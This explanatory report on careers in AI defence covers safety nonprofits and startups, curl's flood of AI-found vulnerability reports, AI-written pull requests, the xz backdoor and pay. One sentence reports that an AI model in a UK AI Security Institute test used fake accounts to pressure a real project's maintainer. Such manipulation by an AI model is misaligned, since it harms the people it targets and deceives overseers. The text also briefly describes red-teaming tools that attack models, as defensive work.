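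METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists hosted by the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for joint work with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. This was roughly two years after Barnes left OpenAI. METR has since received money from many foundations and individuals, and earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

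METR still aims to assess dangerous abilities, and it now also studies whether AI agents take actions that nobody intended and whether anyone could catch them. It didn't take up certification, but it prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measured abilities, and many developers have adopted policies built on the idea.

Independence made it harder for METR to recruit. Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limited hiring to some degree, given how much the labs were paying. At that time METR still accepted donations from individual lab employees, with restrictions. It has since ruled out such donations, which suggests that its finances improved enough for it to be stricter.

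Promptfoo is an example of a company that a lab bought. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo built a free, open-source program that developers use to find weaknesses in their own AI applications by attacking them, and sold further tools to large companies. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company, saying that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted its tools. The companies have not disclosed the price. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier valuation of $119 million, after Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz backed a $22 million investment round.

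Webster said he started Promptfoo because developers needed a practical way to secure AI systems, and that joining OpenAI would let the team do this faster. That may well be true for customers of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents, which is to have the tests built in. OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project, but the founders no longer have the final say on how well it serves people who use other companies' models. Sales like this are uncommon. SecurityWeek counted 426 security mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

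In April 2025 Thibodeau wrote that Coordinal was moving towards nonprofit status but might still work as a startup, which could bring more money into safety. It became a company, raised a small investment, and closed in 2026 after failing to raise enough for its plans. By then the labs' own coding agents did much of what its software did.

### When customers pay for safety

Some founders argue that a company can do good simply by selling well, if its customers are paying for the same thing that reduces risk. The fullest version is in Landes and Mawby (2026), in *AI Safety Needs Startups*. Both have an interest in the conclusion, since Josh Landes helped start a programme for founders at the training organisation BlueDot and Lysander Mawby is building an AI safety company. Their argument needs four premises:

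1. Somebody suffers or fears a harm from AI and has the money to prevent it.
2. That buyer can tell a product that prevents the harm from one that doesn't.
3. As the company grows, its customers continue to want things that reduce risk.
4. Without the company, the product would have arrived later or not at all.

The first premise holds for many present harms. A bank that loses money to fraud, for example, will pay to stop it. The startup Andon Labs expects people to pay for solutions to later problems too, once those problems hurt them. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, the investor Geoff Ralston compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which he values at $300 billion a year and which lets companies do business online. He is describing the kind of company his own Safe AI Fund invests in. One of its companies protects small businesses from attacks, and another supplies cryptographic proof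 of where an AI computation is taking place.

The premise fails when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 5% chance each year of a serious failure that would cost the company $1 million and outsiders $20 million. A monitoring product that halves the chance is worth $25,000 a year to the company and $525,000 to the company and outsiders combined. At a price of $100,000, the company won't buy it, though society would gain much if it did. A law that made the company pay for the outsiders' losses would give it a reason to buy.

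Neither Ralston nor Landes and Mawby deny this. Landes and Mawby call markets terrible at pricing safety, but argue that companies have to build a safety product before governments can require anyone to use it. Ralston says that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems and ubiquitous surveillance. He also donates to METR, which suggests that he believes this. The argument is therefore much stronger for companies that deal with fraud, break-ins and faulty agents than for companies meant to prevent a catastrophe.

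The second premise, as Landes and Mawby see it, is that revenue provides a reality check that grant-funded researchers lack, because a researcher can work on the wrong problem for years as long as grantmakers stay convinced. But revenue only shows that someone wanted the product. A company may buy a safety test because a regulator or a large client demands a certificate, and then the cheapest test that produces the certificate suits it best. Thibodeau had heard a similar complaint that evaluation startups would "safety-wash" the labs by making them look more careful than they were. Coefficient Giving also warns founders that revenue won't necessarily track the effect they care about.

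Founders can address this by choosing buyers who lose money if the test is wrong. Ralston's fund has invested in the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. Unlike a client that only needs to show a certificate to somebody else, an insurer that has to pay for failures has good reason to check that the certificate is reliable, at least for the losses it insures.

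The third premise is about what happens as the company grows. A commenter on Landes and Mawby's essay objected that AI safety companies almost inevitably make things worse. The strongest example in the replies is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now advances the most capable models. The counterargument is that there are too few cases to establish a pattern, and that Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In the discussion of Thibodeau's post, another critic first said that every for-profit started by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then limited the claim to companies building general frontier models. The critic thought companies with a narrow focus and almost no chance of speeding up such models were probably beneficial.

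That narrower claim is more plausible, and Irregular and Promptfoo are examples of the narrower kind of company. Landes and Mawby's own answer to the worry is less convincing. They say that a company's drift from its original mission is often good, because the mission may have been ill-conceived and customers push the company towards real problems. This is sometimes true, but it assumes that whatever customers pay for is what matters, and the certificate buyer and the $525,000 product both give reason to doubt that.

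### Competition from frontier labs

The fourth premise is that the new company adds something. Landes and Mawby point out that online card payments existed from the 1990s, but nobody made them easy for developers until Stripe did in 2010. Even if someone else would eventually build a safety product, having it six months earlier could matter a lot when AI is changing this quickly.

Unlike payments, AI security is something the labs now sell themselves. Cyber-defence is about to become a major business for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger than Existential*. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the infrastructure company Modal, told them that Modal used the labs' models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze of the startup Town said continuous monitoring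 had become cheap enough to be worth doing. This is good for defence as a whole, but bad for a new company whose product amounts to asking a lab's model to look for flaws. The lab sees what customers ask for, pays less to run its own model, and can include the feature in a service they already use.

Founders disagree about whether demand will last. One told Dotan and colleagues that the tools were mostly fixing flaws in old systems, so spending might rise sharply and then fall once those flaws were gone. Lahav expects it to last, with companies using many AI agents just to monitor other agents. He recalls Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicting a hundred security agents for every productive one. Both men would profit from such demand, and Lahav thinks developers can build more of the protection into the models than Huang assumes.

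Landes and Mawby argue that there is room for organisations outside the labs because most AI runs in businesses, governments and consumer products. They compare AI defence to fraud prevention, which doesn't happen only at the bank that releases the money. A request to an AI application likewise passes through several companies' software, and each company can add a check. A startup that works with every lab's models can also serve customers who don't want to depend on a single lab.

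Dotan and colleagues note the irony of buying protection from the people who caused the problem, but suspect that customers may not have much choice. A lab is badly placed, however, to sell independent tests of its own models. An engineer who wants to found an organisation to provide such tests has to decide whether to charge the labs, as Irregular does, or raise money from donors.

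## Volunteer open-source work: what maintainers do and what AI has changed

Volunteers can start without customers, donors or an employer, but they need a project that will accept their work. They usually contribute through a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer must accept or reject. The change protects users only after a maintainer has checked it and put it into a release. AI tools have made changes much faster to write, but maintainers still have to decide which ones to trust.

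### Two kinds of project

Some open-source projects are made specifically for AI defence. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the results. garak sends a model a large collection of known attacks, such as attempts to make it ignore its instructions, and reports which ones worked. PyRIT is more of a toolkit that testers can use to build attacks that run over a whole conversation and adapt to the model's answers. Interpretability libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight let researchers read and alter the numbers inside a model while it runs, to find out how it reaches an answer.

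Salaried staff maintain most of the testing tools. The institute's engineers develop Inspect, Nvidia employees maintain garak, and PyRIT comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses. Academics and volunteers have a larger role in the interpretability libraries. A research group at Northeastern University develops nnsight. The researcher Neel Nanda started TransformerLens, and other people later took over much of its maintenance.

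A volunteer who contributes to Inspect or PyRIT therefore sends work to people whose employer has its own plans for the tool. The advantage is that someone is paid to read contributions. Volunteers can also add a lot without changing the core code, for example by writing a new evaluation for Inspect or a new attack for garak.

The other kind of project is ordinary software that everyone's security depends on. curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, has many billions of installations. Work on it counts as AI defence because attackers can use AI to look for flaws in it. It also relies much more on volunteers. The six people who assess curl's security reports and make the project's decisions are not paid for that role, although a few people in the project sell curl support (Stenberg, *The 2026 curl team*, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, documents its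 security work in unusual detail.

### From a report to a released fix

*A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which the project fixed in October 2026. curl can run several transfers over one connection, and during some uploads it kept using memory it had already released. An attacker who controlled what went into that memory next could make curl do something its developers never intended and, at worst, run the attacker's own code. Anthropic found and reported the flaw.

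Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, sets out how the team handles a report. For a serious flaw the steps are roughly these:

1. The report arrives in a private tracker. On average, someone on the team answers within an hour.
2. Several members assess it, which takes anything from hours to days. They run the reporter's code and ask questions. They dismiss most reports, or move them to the public list of ordinary bugs.
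3. If the flaw is real, the team and the reporter work out what triggers it and how much harm it could do, agree on a severity and write a first patch.
4. The team writes an advisory that names the affected versions, the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixes it.
5. About a week before the release, the team warns the people who package open-source operating systems, so that they can prepare updates.
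6. About 48 hours before the release, the team adds the fix to the public code. It waits this long because anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw.
7. On release day, the team publishes the new version, the advisory and the original report.

Anthropic's report came with a packaged environment in which the maintainers could reproduce the flaw, which makes it easier to assess. But curl's October release contained 24 security fixes, a record for the project, and Stenberg also had to apply them to three older versions he still supports *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*. If every flaw affected all three versions, that meant 72 further changes.

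Other projects then have to adopt the new version. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warn that an application may contain many open-source components, and that each needs its own patch and release, one after another, before the application is safe (reported in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

Maintainers spend most of their time assessing reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a talk in October, Stenberg (2026) writes that assessment takes hours to days per report and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. Suppose ten reports arrive, each takes three hours to assess, and two need fixes that take an hour each. The maintainers spend 30 hours assessing and two hours fixing, so an AI that wrote perfect patches instantly would save them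 only two of the 32 hours.

### From false reports to too many good ones

In 2025 curl received many vulnerability reports that AI had made up. In his slides, Stenberg examines one that cited a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and invented output from a debugging tool. Programmers call such worthless AI output "slop". A person can generate a false report in a minute, but an experienced maintainer has to spend time disproving it. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports, which removed one reason to send them.

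By April the false reports had almost stopped. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, quotes Stenberg as saying that curl was getting "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports", nearly all made with AI. Ending the rewards may have discouraged some of the worst reporters, but it can't explain the increase in good reports, which is more likely due to better models.

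The good reports were harder to cope with. curl received three or four reports a week in September 2025 and seven in one week of April 2026. By May it was getting more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes, and Stenberg's wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. In October about ten arrived each day for several days in a row, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Meanwhile the security team had shrunk from seven people to six.

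In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the advice he often gets to ignore anything an AI wrote. He says the reports are typically accurate, though far too long, and that leaving real flaws in place would betray curl's users. All of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent, so a rule against AI would have excluded every one.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says more than 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. He concedes that each report will take as much work as before, and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix comes out. He describes the change as a way to survive, and thinks few projects could handle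 this volume of reports for long.

Early in November curl also let Anthropic scan its code through a service for important open-source projects. One email brought 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers decided after days of work:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, in each case of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
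| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but its assessment of the danger was right in only five. In the one case it got completely wrong, it proposed replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so they might have accepted a few more of the findings a year earlier. Users had never run into many of the bugs. Eleven remained unfixed two weeks after the email, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

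All this leaves less time for improving curl. By mid-November the project had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* that making room for development had become a challenge.

### Checking findings before maintainers see them

GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft tried to do some of the assessment for maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix. The manual checks took about two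 days per project.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that just reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour. At 30 minutes each, 2,000 unfiltered findings would take 1,000 hours to read, about half a year of full-time work. The 99 checked reports would take about 50 hours, spread over six projects.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported flaws and released 14 of those fixes. That is good progress for volunteers, but users were still exposed to most of the flaws. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

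Microsoft announced a new security model alongside these results, so it had a reason to present them well. The six projects also came from a list of projects that GitHub already funds, and their maintainers may be better organised than most. Still, the pilot is decent evidence that a few people who check findings carefully can save maintainers a lot of time. Someone outside Microsoft could do this checking if they can tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

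### AI-written pull requests

Maintainers of other projects have more trouble with pull requests than with security reports. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* presented a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Among the maintainers, 59% said contributions had grown since generative AI arrived. Respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, and the estimate was 31% for projects with more than 50 contributors.

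Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, points out limits of the survey behind the 25% figure. The figure is an average of 111 people's estimates, not a count of pull requests. The foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters, social media and partners, including Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the study. People annoyed by AI contributions may also have been more likely to respond.

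Contributors estimated that AI roughly halved the time they spent writing code. If someone who used to send one change a week now sends two, the maintainer has twice as much to review. Three in four maintainers use AI to help with reviews, by summarising changes or looking for errors, but 64% of maintainers on large projects said reviews had become longer. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, the foundation's own account, Carter gives a plausible reason: many submissions look clean at first but don't fit the project's design or lack proper tests. Reviewers used to be able to reject bad code quickly from its appearance.

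For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests described as slop or something similar in their title or label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests up to the end of July 2026, in only 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then stayed about level.

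Less than 1% of the projects had any flagged slop, which seems hard to reconcile with the figure of a quarter of all pull requests. But the method misses bad pull requests that maintainers close without labelling, and part of the rise may reflect wider use of the label. The count is best read as a minimum, and the survey as an impression from people affected by the problem. Neither gives a reliable estimate of the share of pull requests that are slop across open source as a whole.

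The count of 1,786 slop pull requests is more useful for showing who sends them and where they go. Two projects received 42% of them, and one was transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, which many AI-defence tools build on. The pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent just one, so blocking repeat offenders won't help much. Senders admitted using AI in only 14% of the pull requests. Most maintainers closed or labelled the pull requests without giving a reason, so the senders learned little from the rejection.

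Maintainers accept a good deal of AI-assisted code. Nesbitt (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages for changes whose records explicitly mention an AI tool. The share of changes that did so rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The true share of AI-assisted changes must be higher, since many people don't declare their use of AI. Nearly all of the growth came from people who credited an AI assistant. Changes under an autonomous agent's own name made up about 0.4% of the total at both the start and the end of the period.

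### Projects that depend on one or two people

Many maintainers had quit projects or considered quitting before AI added to their work. In an older survey, Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. They most often blamed competing demands from life and work, followed by loss of interest and burnout. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 63% of maintainers on large projects named burnout as a concern and 60% named the quality of contributions. With so few respondents, the difference between the two figures means little, but both are high.

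A large project can survive losing a maintainer, but 11 of 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers rely on had only one or two regular contributors, according to a Reddit user's count reported in Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026). A regular contributor was anyone who had made at least ten changes between October 2025 and October 2026.

The method has several weaknesses:

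- It counts the people who write changes and misses those who mainly review them or answer reports, although reviewing is the work in shortest supply.
- Some old programs are nearly finished. A project that needs fifteen changes a year can't have many people making ten each.
- The author chose the 23 projects, so they can't tell us what share of all open-source projects is in this position.
- Two people may be enough if they have prepared. Paul Eggert made 218 of the past year's 251 changes to the time zone database, which billions of phones use to work out local time, but in 2020 he asked for another contributor, Tim Parenti, to become his official backup.

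Relying on so few maintainers is worrying because attackers can take advantage of one who is tired and alone. In June 2022 Lasse Collin, who maintained the compression tool xz, told its mailing list that the project was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited his capacity. Accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens had been complaining for months about slow progress. Meanwhile, someone called Jia Tan was contributing good fixes, and Collin gave them wider access to the project. In 2023 Jia Tan made 304 changes to xz and Collin made 172.

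In February 2024 Jia Tan released versions of xz with a hidden way into Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the bad versions. Nobody has found out who Jia Tan was, and Collin is again xz's only regular contributor. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model also used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real project.

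An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, which is maintained by a small group of core developers, some of them paid by a foundation. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found two critical flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and the PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026.

Word of the flaws got out early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. Once the fixes were out, everyone who ran a PHP site had to install them. Stenberg, for example, upgraded his blog in the same week that he was sorting through ten curl reports a day. By 26 October attackers had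 broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had heard of no mass exploitation.

The outcome was fairly good, and AI had helped defenders find the flaws first. But the leak left the developers less time to finish their work in private, and the world's websites had no other team to turn to that knew the code as well. More volunteers that week would have helped little, because it takes months or years to learn a project well enough to judge a critical fix.

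### What a newcomer can usefully do

A newcomer helps most by doing work that a maintainer would otherwise have to do. If a maintainer could fix a small bug in 20 minutes but needs 40 minutes to review a stranger's pull request for it, the project loses 20 minutes, even if the code is correct. Running a popular AI model over a famous project and sending in the results is also likely to take more of the maintainers' time than it saves, because other people are running the same tools and sending the same findings.

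curl's maintainers have asked for specific kinds of help. They want people to comment on reports that are still under assessment, propose fixes, review other people's fixes and check that advisories are accurate. One good first task is to find out when a flaw first appeared, by testing older versions until the change that caused it turns up. The work is slow, but a maintainer can check the answer in a minute or two.

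Volunteers can also look for what a fix has missed. Whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers with AI tools immediately search the nearby code for similar mistakes. Stenberg hopes that public handling will lead some of them to do this before the release, which would save the team a second round of work.

Volunteers may help most by judging how serious a reported flaw is, because AI is still bad at this. Many of the reports that curl receives depend on strange combinations of options. An engineer who has used the library at work for years can often tell whether any real application would use such a combination, and can say so in two sentences. This takes experience with the software rather than a background in security research.

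For those who do send code, maintainers' complaints suggest some habits:

- Read the project's rules on AI first. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 35% of the respondents who answered the question said that their project formally allowed AI-assisted contributions, 10% said that it banned them, and the rest had no policy yet.
- Finish one change before starting another. curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, with or without AI.
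- Explain the problem briefly in your own words. Stenberg suspects that some people paste in long AI explanations because they don't understand the change themselves.
- Test the change, and declare any use of AI. The Linux kernel asks for a line that names the tool and the model.

The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has a new guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI. It covers everything from isolating the AI tool to validating its findings, according to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026).

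Much of this also applies to AI-defence tools. A new attack for garak, for instance, is only useful if garak can detect whether it worked. A contributor can run the attack against several models, check the answers by hand and report how often the automatic verdict was wrong. The maintainer then has far less to check. Fixing an existing test that gives wrong verdicts may be more useful than adding a new one.

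It also helps to stay with one project. Raskin and colleagues cite research on 294 repositories in which maintainers accepted a falling share of pull requests, and the acceptance rate for one-time contributors fell relative to everyone else's. Since the xz backdoor, maintainers have had good reason to be wary of a helpful stranger who asks for more access, so a newcomer should expect trust to take a long time and shouldn't press for it. Stefan Eissing made his first change to curl about five years ago, and his name is now on more lines of its production code than anyone else's, including Stenberg's. Few volunteers can do that much, but on a project with a single maintainer, a second person who knows the code well enough to publish an urgent fix would make a big difference.

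## Income: salaries, founders' returns and the cost of unpaid work

A salaried job is the most reliable way to earn a good income from AI defence. Founders who attract venture capital have earned more on average, but a few huge payouts account for that average. Most open-source maintainers earn nothing from their projects.

### What employers pay

In early 2026 METR advertised research jobs with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and said it might pay exceptional researchers much more. By August its highest advertised salary was $503,000, according to 金融界. The research jobs include software engineering, but METR might not offer the same pay to an engineer who only wants to build infrastructure.

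In 2025, Anthropic often advertised software engineering jobs with base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $405,000, plus equity. CrowdStrike, a large US security firm, offered roughly $140,000 to $215,000 plus equity for some senior engineering jobs that year. The UK AI Security Institute offered its technical staff £65,000 to £145,000.

| Employer and job | Advertised yearly pay | Equity |
|---|---|---|
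| METR, research staff (2026) | $250,000 to $450,000 | No |
| Anthropic, software engineers (2025) | About $300,000 to $405,000 | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, some senior engineers (2025) | About $140,000 to $215,000 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (2025) | £65,000 to £145,000 | No |

The 2025 salaries may well be higher now. At $1.30 to the pound, the institute's top salary was about $190,000, just over half the midpoint of METR's range. The institute also paid nearly 29% of basic salary into a pension, and living in the San Francisco Bay Area is expensive, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

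Pay varies a lot between countries. In Israel, where Irregular started, developers of generative AI earned an average of 46,800 shekels a month (about $155,000 a year at the time) in the first half of 2025, according to recruitment data in Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). By September 2026, employers were offering the most sought-after researchers up to 90,000 shekels a month, plus stock options.

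### How equity works

Employees usually earn their equity gradually, which is called vesting. Suppose a listed company grants a new engineer 5,000 shares worth $80 each. Under a common four-year schedule, she gets nothing if she leaves in the first year. A quarter of the shares vest on her first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly amounts. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps 1,875 shares. They would be worth $150,000 at the original price, but $112,500 if the price had fallen to $60.

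These shares are restricted stock units, which turn into ordinary shares when they vest. Many startups instead grant options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. An option to buy a share at $80 brings a gain of $40 if the share price rises to $120, but is not worth using if the price falls to $60.

Options in a startup are particularly hard to value. As Globes points out, any gain depends on the company's success, the terms of the options and whether the employee can sell the shares. People who leave a startup often have only about three months to use their vested options, and may have to pay thousands of dollars for shares they cannot yet sell.

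### What Anthropic's listing did for employees

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering at $83 a share. At that price, the shares covered by staff options and restricted stock units were worth about $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Divided among roughly 5,300 employees, that is $43.9 million each. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that employees have to pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which reduces the figure per employee by about $1 million.

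Most employees have much less than the average, because the earliest ones hold so much. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, which would mean that nearly half had less. The same estimate puts 600 early employees above $100 million each, while *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the number at 400 or more. Both estimates are of paper wealth before tax.

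The sale brought employees little cash. Existing holders sold fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and the money from the rest went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). Employees gained a public market in which to sell their shares later. Staff, former staff and other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further batches become available on fixed dates from 15 December, and after each set of financial results over the following year. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

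Nobody knows what the shares will be worth by then. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 the next day. They fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

Employees had been able to sell some shares before the listing. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reported in February that Anthropic was offering to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from current and former staff. The offer valued the company at about a third of its value at the listing price. Those who sold missed the later rise in value, but selling was a sensible way to reduce risk for someone with most of their wealth in one company.

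An engineer who joins Anthropic now is unlikely to make a similar gain. A share that an early employee could buy for $2.91 had risen more than 28-fold, to $83, by the listing. Another rise of that size would value the company at over $30 trillion. New staff may still receive generous equity, but it will be more like a salary that moves with the share price. Employees also receive a special class of shares that carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so these add nothing to their income.

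### What founders receive

Founders usually pay themselves less than they could earn elsewhere and hope to make up the difference when they sell the company or take it public. The average pay of chief executives at venture-backed startups was just over $140,000 in 2023, according to the accounting firm Kruze Consulting, which based the figure on its own clients. Founders who have not yet raised money often earn nothing.

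The best-known study of founders' payouts is Robert Hall and Susan Woodward's *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), which covers about 22,000 US companies that raised venture capital over some twenty years. Founders received an average of $5.8 million when they sold or listed their company, but almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars. The quarter or so who received anything therefore averaged about $23 million. Hall and Woodward calculated that, for someone with a normal dislike of risk, founding such a company was hardly better than a safe salaried job.

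The data are old and cover many kinds of technology, so the odds for an AI security company may differ. The study also leaves out founders who never raised venture capital, and most of them presumably did worse.

Founders can receive nothing even when their company sells for millions, because investors have the right to get their money back first. Suppose investors put $22 million into a company for a 40% stake and the founders own the other 60%. When the company is sold, the investors can take either their $22 million or 40% of the price.

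- If the price is $20 million, the investors take all of it.
- If the price is $30 million, the investors take $22 million and the founders share $8 million, although 60% of the price would be $18 million.
- If the price is $100 million, the investors do better with their 40%, and the founders share $60 million.

In practice the founders' share is usually smaller, since employees own part of the company too.

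Nonprofit founders earn only their salary, so their future income is easier to calculate. Those with a secure grant may earn more than startup founders for the first few years, but they can't make up for low early pay with a large payout later.

### A job and a startup compared

The following example uses assumed numbers, all before tax. An employee earns $300,000 a year for four years, or $1.2 million in all. A founder draws $120,000 a year, or $480,000 in all, and has a 10% chance of a further $10 million at the end. The founder's expected total, meaning the average over many founders in this position, is:

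0.9 × $480,000 + 0.1 × $10,480,000 = $1,480,000

The founder's expected earnings are therefore $280,000 higher than the employee's. But that average is raised by the winnings of one founder in ten, and the other nine end up with $480,000 each. The certainty equivalent accounts for this risk by giving the guaranteed sum that a person would value as much as the gamble.

To calculate it, we need an assumption about how much people value extra money. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of a person's money is worth the same to them, so going from $500,000 to $1 million adds as much as going from $5 million to $10 million. With no other savings, the founder's certainty equivalent is:

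$480,000^0.9 × $10,480,000^0.1 ≈ $653,000

Success would double the founder's $480,000 about 4.4 times. A 10% chance of success is worth a tenth as much, or 0.44 of a doubling, which raises $480,000 to about $653,000. The gamble is therefore worth little more than half of the employee's $1.2 million. Economists often use a more cautious assumption, a relative risk aversion of two, which lowers the gamble's value to $531,000.

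The result depends heavily on the odds and on the founder's savings:

| Chance of the $10 million | Expected total | Certainty equivalent, no savings | Certainty equivalent, $1 million in savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $980,000 | $560,000 | $640,000 |
| 10% | $1,480,000 | $653,000 | $816,000 |
| 20% | $2,480,000 | $889,000 | $1,229,000 |
| 30% | $3,480,000 | $1,211,000 | $1,736,000 |

A founder without savings needs about a 30% chance of success for the startup to be worth as much as the job. With $1 million in savings, about 19% is enough, because failure does less damage to someone who already has money. With the original 10% chance of success, the founder would need nearly $10 million in savings. If the job also includes equity worth $100,000 a year, the founder without savings needs a 39% chance.

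Being able to stop early helps the founder even more than $1 million in savings. Suppose the nine in ten who fail find out after 18 months, close the company and immediately take the $300,000 job for the remaining two and a half years. They earn $930,000 over the four years instead of $480,000. With the same 10% chance of success and no savings, the certainty equivalent rises to about $1.18 million, almost as much as the job pays over four years. Founders who can easily get a good job afterwards may therefore benefit from setting a date by which the company must have customers or new investment.

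The certainty equivalent can also be the wrong measure for someone who plans to give the money away. A person's tenth million may do little for them, but it could pay for nearly as much defence work as the first. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to ABC News. Founders with similar plans have reason to give more weight to the expected total, as long as they can live on $120,000 a year.

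### What unpaid hours cost

A volunteer who spends ten hours a week on an open-source project for 48 weeks a year gives 480 hours. A $300,000 salary for 2,000 hours of work comes to $150 an hour, and at that rate the volunteer's time is worth $72,000 a year.

The volunteer loses that income only if someone would have paid for those hours. A freelance consultant who turns down clients to maintain a project may well lose the full $72,000. If the consultant could have found paid work for only 120 of the hours, the loss is $18,000. A salaried engineer who volunteers in the evenings usually loses no income, because the employer wouldn't have paid for more hours. The engineer does give up rest and time with other people, which matters but isn't lost income.

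Few projects could pay close to $150 an hour. The ESLint project, which makes a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, is unusual in paying its regular team by the hour. In 2025 it paid senior members $80 an hour and more junior ones $50. At those rates, someone working 480 hours would earn between $24,000 and $38,400.

### Who pays maintainers

In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of businesses, 60% of maintainers were unpaid, about the same as the year before. Gooding (2024), in *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source*, reports that the survey had 437 respondents and that 61% of the unpaid maintainers worked on their projects alone. 81% said they would prefer to be paid a predictable monthly income, and 7% preferred a single lump sum.

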